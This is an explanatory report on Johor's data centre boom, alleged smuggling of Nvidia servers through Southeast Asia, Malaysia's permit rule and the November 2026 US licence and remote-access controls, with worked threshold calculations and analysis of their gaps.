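Singapore paused approvals of large new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because the industry was straining its land, water and electricity. It has since allowed new ones that meet sustainability requirements, but the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), a regional economic monitoring body, considers those terms less workable for the largest cloud companies. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) finds that Malaysia had plentiful water and the lowest average electricity price of the five Southeast Asian economies it compared. A July 2025 change to Malaysia's electricity tariffs may raise data centres' bills by 10–14%, which would reduce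 the country's price advantage.

Johor also benefits from being close to Singapore. Data can reach Singapore's undersea cables quickly, and technicians who live there can cross the border for urgent repairs. Johor had almost no data centre capacity in 2020, but by 2024 it had around 80% of Malaysia's operating capacity.

In mid-2026, Johor had 1,110 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity in operation and 602 MW under construction, according to the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield (Foo, 2026, *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*). Operators had announced another 2,486 MW (Yaacob, 2026, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*). Johor has nearly caught up with Singapore, which has 1,118 MW in operation according to another consultancy, Knight Frank (EdgeProp, *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline*).

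Counts of data centre capacity differ, especially for capacity under construction. The consultancy JLL reported 850 MW completed and 1,800 MW under construction in Johor Bahru, the state capital, in April 2026 (Ong, *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*). JLL may define "under construction" more loosely than Cushman & Wakefield, which counts a project only if work has begun on the site and the operator has announced an opening date.

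### How Singapore companies use Johor

Several of the companies building in Johor are based in Singapore. DayOne, one of the largest, raised a further RM15 billion from seven banks in October 2026, doubling its Johor financing to RM30 billion, Hsiao reported in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (2026). Digital Edge, another Singapore operator, bought a site of about 50 acres in Johor in April for US$85 million. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba have invested in the state, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Other operators there include NTT of Japan, ZDATA of China and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the US investment firm Bain Capital.

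Customers can divide their work between Singapore and Johor. Singapore remains the main location for critical services and those that need very fast responses, according to w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI*. A slightly slower connection matters little for training an AI model, which can take weeks, so it makes sense to do that work in Johor, where power and land are cheaper.

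These business links make trade between Singapore and Malaysia harder to interpret. A Singapore company may order servers, pay for them in Singapore and send them to its own data centre in Johor. Its paperwork could look much like that of a trader planning to send the servers on to China. A shipment from Singapore to Malaysia is therefore weak evidence of diversion by itself, and someone would need to check whether the servers reached the data centre and stayed there.

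Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya campus has computing power equivalent to 584,000 H100s and uses 473 MW. This is close to Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled to China. The figure is uncertain because Epoch inferred it from company statements, images of the buildings and cooling equipment, and assumptions about which chips were available. It also assumed that four buildings still unfinished in April were fully running by October. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips, and nothing in its estimate suggests that they are there unlawfully.

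### Johor's limits on new projects

Johor has become more selective about new data centres. AMRO found that the state rejected around 30% of applications submitted between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. In late 2025 the state banned two categories of data centre that need up to 50 million litres of water a day. Operators must also show where the electricity for new projects will come from, and the state increasingly expects it to be renewable.

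Residents of southern Johor have protested against one data centre complex. In late November 2026, Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said the state would not sacrifice people's wellbeing to attract investment (The Star, *Johor won't sacrifice people's wellbeing for data centre investments*, 2026). The restrictions on data centres in Johor could slow the growth of computing capacity there, but they concern water, power and efficiency, and do not help identify the companies using the chips.

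### Chinese customers and chips that stay

Teoh reports that people in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. There is no public register to check this against. If the estimate is right and Johor has about 1,110 MW of the total, then at least 400 MW in Johor must serve that market, even if every data centre elsewhere in Malaysia does too. This figure is only a rough guide because it combines numbers from different sources.

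Not all of this capacity is used for controlled chips. Data centres also store files, stream video and run ordinary business software. Social media platforms accounted for 61% of the 260 MW leased in Johor in the first half of 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025), and may use some of it for AI and some for other services.

A Chinese company can use controlled chips in Johor without anyone breaking the permit rule. Suppose a cloud company buys 1,000 servers and installs them near Johor Bahru. It needs no Malaysian licence to import them. A Chinese firm rents the servers, and its engineers log in from Shenzhen, upload their data, train a model and download it. The chips stay in Malaysia, so the cloud company needs no export permit.

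The Strategic Trade Act counts sending technology abroad electronically as an export. But the 2025 directive covers only hardware, such as chips, servers and components, so it does not apply to renting out computing power or downloading a trained model. US law also generally allowed such rentals until the remote access control of November 2026.

The permit rule could therefore stop all smuggling and still leave Chinese companies with access to a large amount of American computing power. That is not a failure if the controls are meant to keep the chips themselves out of China, where the US could not inspect them or cut off their use. But if the aim is to limit the AI models that Chinese companies can train, renting chips in Johor may be nearly as useful to them as smuggling chips into China.

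Nvidia's own terms require its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. The terms apply only to Nvidia's partners, not to every data centre, and the 49% cap still allows a very large business with Chinese customers.

### What Malaysia stands to lose

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data centre investment in 2021, or 0.4% of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion, or 43.9% of the total. Companies may spend the approved money over several years or not at all.

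Much of the money spent building data centres goes abroad because Malaysia imports most of the equipment. AMRO estimates that the country captures around 30% of the value added from capital spending on data centres, compared with around 70% from operating them, mostly through rent and utility bills. Malaysia therefore benefits most when the data centres are full. If Chinese customers do account for half the capacity, losing them would hurt operations, which bring the country the most income.

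Investors had begun to worry about this by 13 November 2026, while still waiting for the new US controls. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's Malaysian cloud partners, had lost RM5.5 billion that week, about an eighth of its market value, as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed. One investment banker said that a data centre unable to import chips would have no computing power to sell, and that no lender would deal with a company once the US began investigating it.

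## US restrictions: from the 2025 draft on Malaysia and Thailand to the 2026 licence rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a licence requirement for AI chips sent to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. US officials had been considering similar controls for more than a year, and Malaysia's lenders had been waiting for them. The 2025 draft covered only Malaysia and Thailand.

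### The draft of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chips bound for Malaysia and Thailand, to stop smugglers sending them on to China. The draft would have let firms headquartered in the US and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence for the first few months. Other exemptions would have protected supply chains, since many chipmakers package and test their products in Southeast Asia. The draft did not cover Singapore, even though the Aperia prosecution had begun there in February.

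The department planned to pair the new licences with the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had announced a week before leaving office in January 2025. That rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also covered the trained parameters of the most powerful AI models, if their developers kept those parameters private. The rule placed countries in tiers with different terms. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it did not formally repeal the rule, which left companies unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

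The US did not adopt the draft rule on Malaysia and Thailand. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the US had planned or considered chip controls on Thailand three times without adopting any. Malaysia announced its own permit rule ten days after news of the draft broke, but there is no public evidence that this persuaded the US to drop the draft.

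Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the delivery address is in Singapore or Malaysia. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that BIS confirmed this in guidance of May 2026. An exporter therefore needed a licence to supply chips for a Chinese company's own data centre in Johor, but the company could rent chips in a data centre owned by someone else.

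### The allegations in Thailand

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other men: Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. Prosecutors allege that the men sold servers to a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, and used a changing group of brokers to send the servers to China. All three have pleaded not guilty. Supermicro does not face charges.

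The men allegedly used false documents and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to a Justice Department statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) adds that they allegedly swapped serial numbers. If this is true, an inspector could have counted the right number of machines with the right labels while the real servers were in China.

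Supermicro's sales to Company-1 reached nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024. The sudden growth led Supermicro to audit the customer and pause shipments that October, though it later resumed them. Before another review in August 2025, Sun allegedly placed dummy servers in warehouses, and Company-1 allegedly paid for entertainment for an auditor. A few days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The hold was still in place when prosecutors filed the indictment.

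In May 2026 Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. OBON had helped create Siam AI, which became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. The same people said OBON had bought $2.5 billion of servers and that some of them had gone to Alibaba. The indictment names neither company, and as of May 2026 US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing.

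Import records lend some support to the identification. OBON's imports of goods under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around the time of Supermicro's October 2024 pause, then climbed in April and May 2025, just before the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for Thailand. This pattern fits the indictment's account of Company-1, but a legitimate buyer would also have had reason to stock up before the rule took effect. The records don't show where the servers went.

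Bloomberg's reporters could not get a reply from OBON. The phone number on its website no longer worked, and staff at its office building turned a reporter away. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Siam AI's chief executive, who had run OBON, said that Siam AI was not involved and that he could not comment on his former company. A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment.

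The Supermicro indictment matters beyond Thailand because it accounts for about half the diverted computing power in Epoch AI's list of known and alleged cases. If the prosecution fails, the evidence for large-scale smuggling through Southeast Asia will be considerably weaker.

### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the new controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect before the end of public comment, on 19 November 2026, and comments are due by 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" chips because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but the two terms refer to the same goods.

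Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers re-exports to these countries and transfers within them, so a Singapore trader may need US permission to sell a server to a local buyer. BIS says it chose these countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Shipments already on their way got a conditional 30-day grace period.

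Chips destined for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier reports the shipments. The reports are monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Amazon can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centres without a licence, while a Singaporean or Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

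BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It can put companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving US exports. The warning to governments could be awkward for Singapore, which maintains that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls.

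The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, as the 2025 draft would have done. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in one of the licensed countries falls outside the controls.

### The control on renting computing power

Before November 2026, US export law generally treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export. BIS took this view in a 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule partly keeps that position and mostly controls the chips according to how a data centre will use them.

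A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Under US export law, a supplier also "knows" this if it is aware of a high probability that it will happen. The control applies to data centres in any foreign country, not only the five. BIS will review applications case by case.

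"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed times bit length that Malaysia's permit rule also uses. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre reaches the threshold when it provides 758 H100s to Chinese companies, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them reach the threshold.

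The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important issues in the public comments. The firm also notes that the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply, so a US chip remains controlled even when it is built into a foreign-made server.

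The control can apply long after delivery. If a data centre bought chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres already providing such services before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

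BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed, because it doesn't see the same security threat in them. The exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, where social media platforms have leased much of the new capacity. But it doesn't cover a social media company that uses rented chips to train a general-purpose chatbot.

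### How the rule would apply in Johor

If a Singapore-owned company wants to install 2,000 H100s in a new data centre in Johor, its supplier needs a US licence to send them, because the chips are going to Malaysia and the owner has no US parent. This applies whoever the customers will be. The supplier or the operator may also need a licence under the remote access control, depending on what the company does with the chips.

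| Use of the chips | Country licence for delivery? | Remote access licence? |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 serve customers in Singapore and Japan | Yes | No |
| 700 serve an AI company in Shanghai | Yes | No: 11.1 million TPP |
| 800 serve the Shanghai company | Yes | Yes: 12.7 million TPP |
| 400 in Johor and 400 at a linked site in Singapore serve the Shanghai company | Yes, for both sites | Yes: 12.7 million TPP in total |
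| 800 run product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | Yes | No |
| 800 serve the Shanghai company, but the data centre has a US parent | No, if the supplier reports the shipments | Yes |

The Shanghai company can't avoid the control by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule applies based on the location of the ultimate parent. Renting through a Japanese reseller wouldn't avoid it either, since the rule covers indirect access. The operator would need to ask the reseller who was using the chips and have some way to check the answer.

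If the operator later sent the servers to China, the older US controls on re-exports would apply, along with Malaysia's permit rule.

### The first effects

Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report of 26 November cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Singapore and others* (2026). Dell and Supermicro then told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt was a temporary measure while the companies worked out how to comply. A long halt would make the licence requirement closer to a ban in practice, especially if it included buyers with US parent companies, which don't need a licence.

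Singapore responded cautiously. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that on 17 November its trade and digital ministries said they were studying the measure, contacting affected companies and discussing its scope and implementation with US authorities. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said the same day that Singapore would work to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that she also pointed to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have all set up activities in the city. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's offer to help the US check how companies use their chips could support Singapore's case for easier licensing, and would make it harder for Washington to accuse the country of tolerating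 evasion.

Thailand's central bank expected the US curbs to have a limited effect, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). Assistant governor Chayawadee Chai-anant said the curbs were not an outright ban and that Thai businesses should manage if they could meet the US requirements and explain their investments. She acknowledged that future data centre investment might suffer, and the bank still had to consult businesses before making a fuller assessment.

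A Thai technology industry source was less optimistic in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). Operators would have to find out who owned their customers, who ultimately used the computing power and whether anyone was passing it on. They would have to pay for these checks and might turn away business, and projects that depended on Chinese tenants might need new plans. The source expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to face the least disruption, and analysts believed some customers wanting more certain access to the latest chips might turn to them.

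The amount of business at risk depends on how much of the region's data centre capacity serves Chinese companies. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of capacity in Southeast Asia at roughly 32–63%. That range is too wide to establish whether these customers are a minority or a majority, and some will fall below the threshold or within the recommender exemption.

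### The arguments over the rule

Supporters think the old system had an obvious gap, since Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years".

The country licences also address a weakness in the checks on physical shipments. Previously, Dell or Supermicro could ship to most buyers in Singapore or Thailand after doing its own checks, and BIS might learn of the sale only later. Now BIS can examine the buyer first. Under the new rule, officials in the OBON case would have seen applications for billions of dollars of servers from a little-known company. They might still have approved them, but they would not have depended on checks by a seller whose co-founder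 was allegedly part of the scheme.

The choice of countries is open to question. There are serious allegations of diversion through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and Indonesian officials found empty racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, since the best-known cases all run through Asia. Smugglers can also move to unlisted countries, and BIS would have to notice the shift before the commerce secretary could add those countries to the list.

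The exemption for US companies has a similar problem, because a smuggler could set up a US parent company to qualify. A US parent doesn't guarantee that a company is honest. The owner of Earthmade Computer, for example, who is accused of smuggling servers to China, ran his business from California. But a US parent does make a company easier for American courts to reach, and the monthly reports would at least give investigators a record of what the company had received.

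Critics have also objected to how the government wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts its own regulations, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen that happen. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the government issued it without first asking for comments. Companies have to comply while they are still arguing about what it means. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", which could lead to disputes over data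 centres whose operators believed they were following the law.

The remote access control will probably be harder to enforce than the country licences. A physical inspection can show that servers are missing, but not that a data centre is renting them to a Chinese customer that hides its ownership. Operators will have to trace ownership through places such as Singapore, where the register of nominee shareholders isn't public. They will also have to distinguish recommender systems from other AI work, often without seeing their customers' data.

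A Chinese company could also stay within the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Splitting the chips makes it much harder to train one very large model, because the chips need fast connections to each other, but it matters less for running finished models. Even a single cluster below the threshold is useful. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which computes about as fast as the H100. On 757 H100s, the same work would take about five months. The threshold therefore restricts the largest training projects much more than it restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in general.
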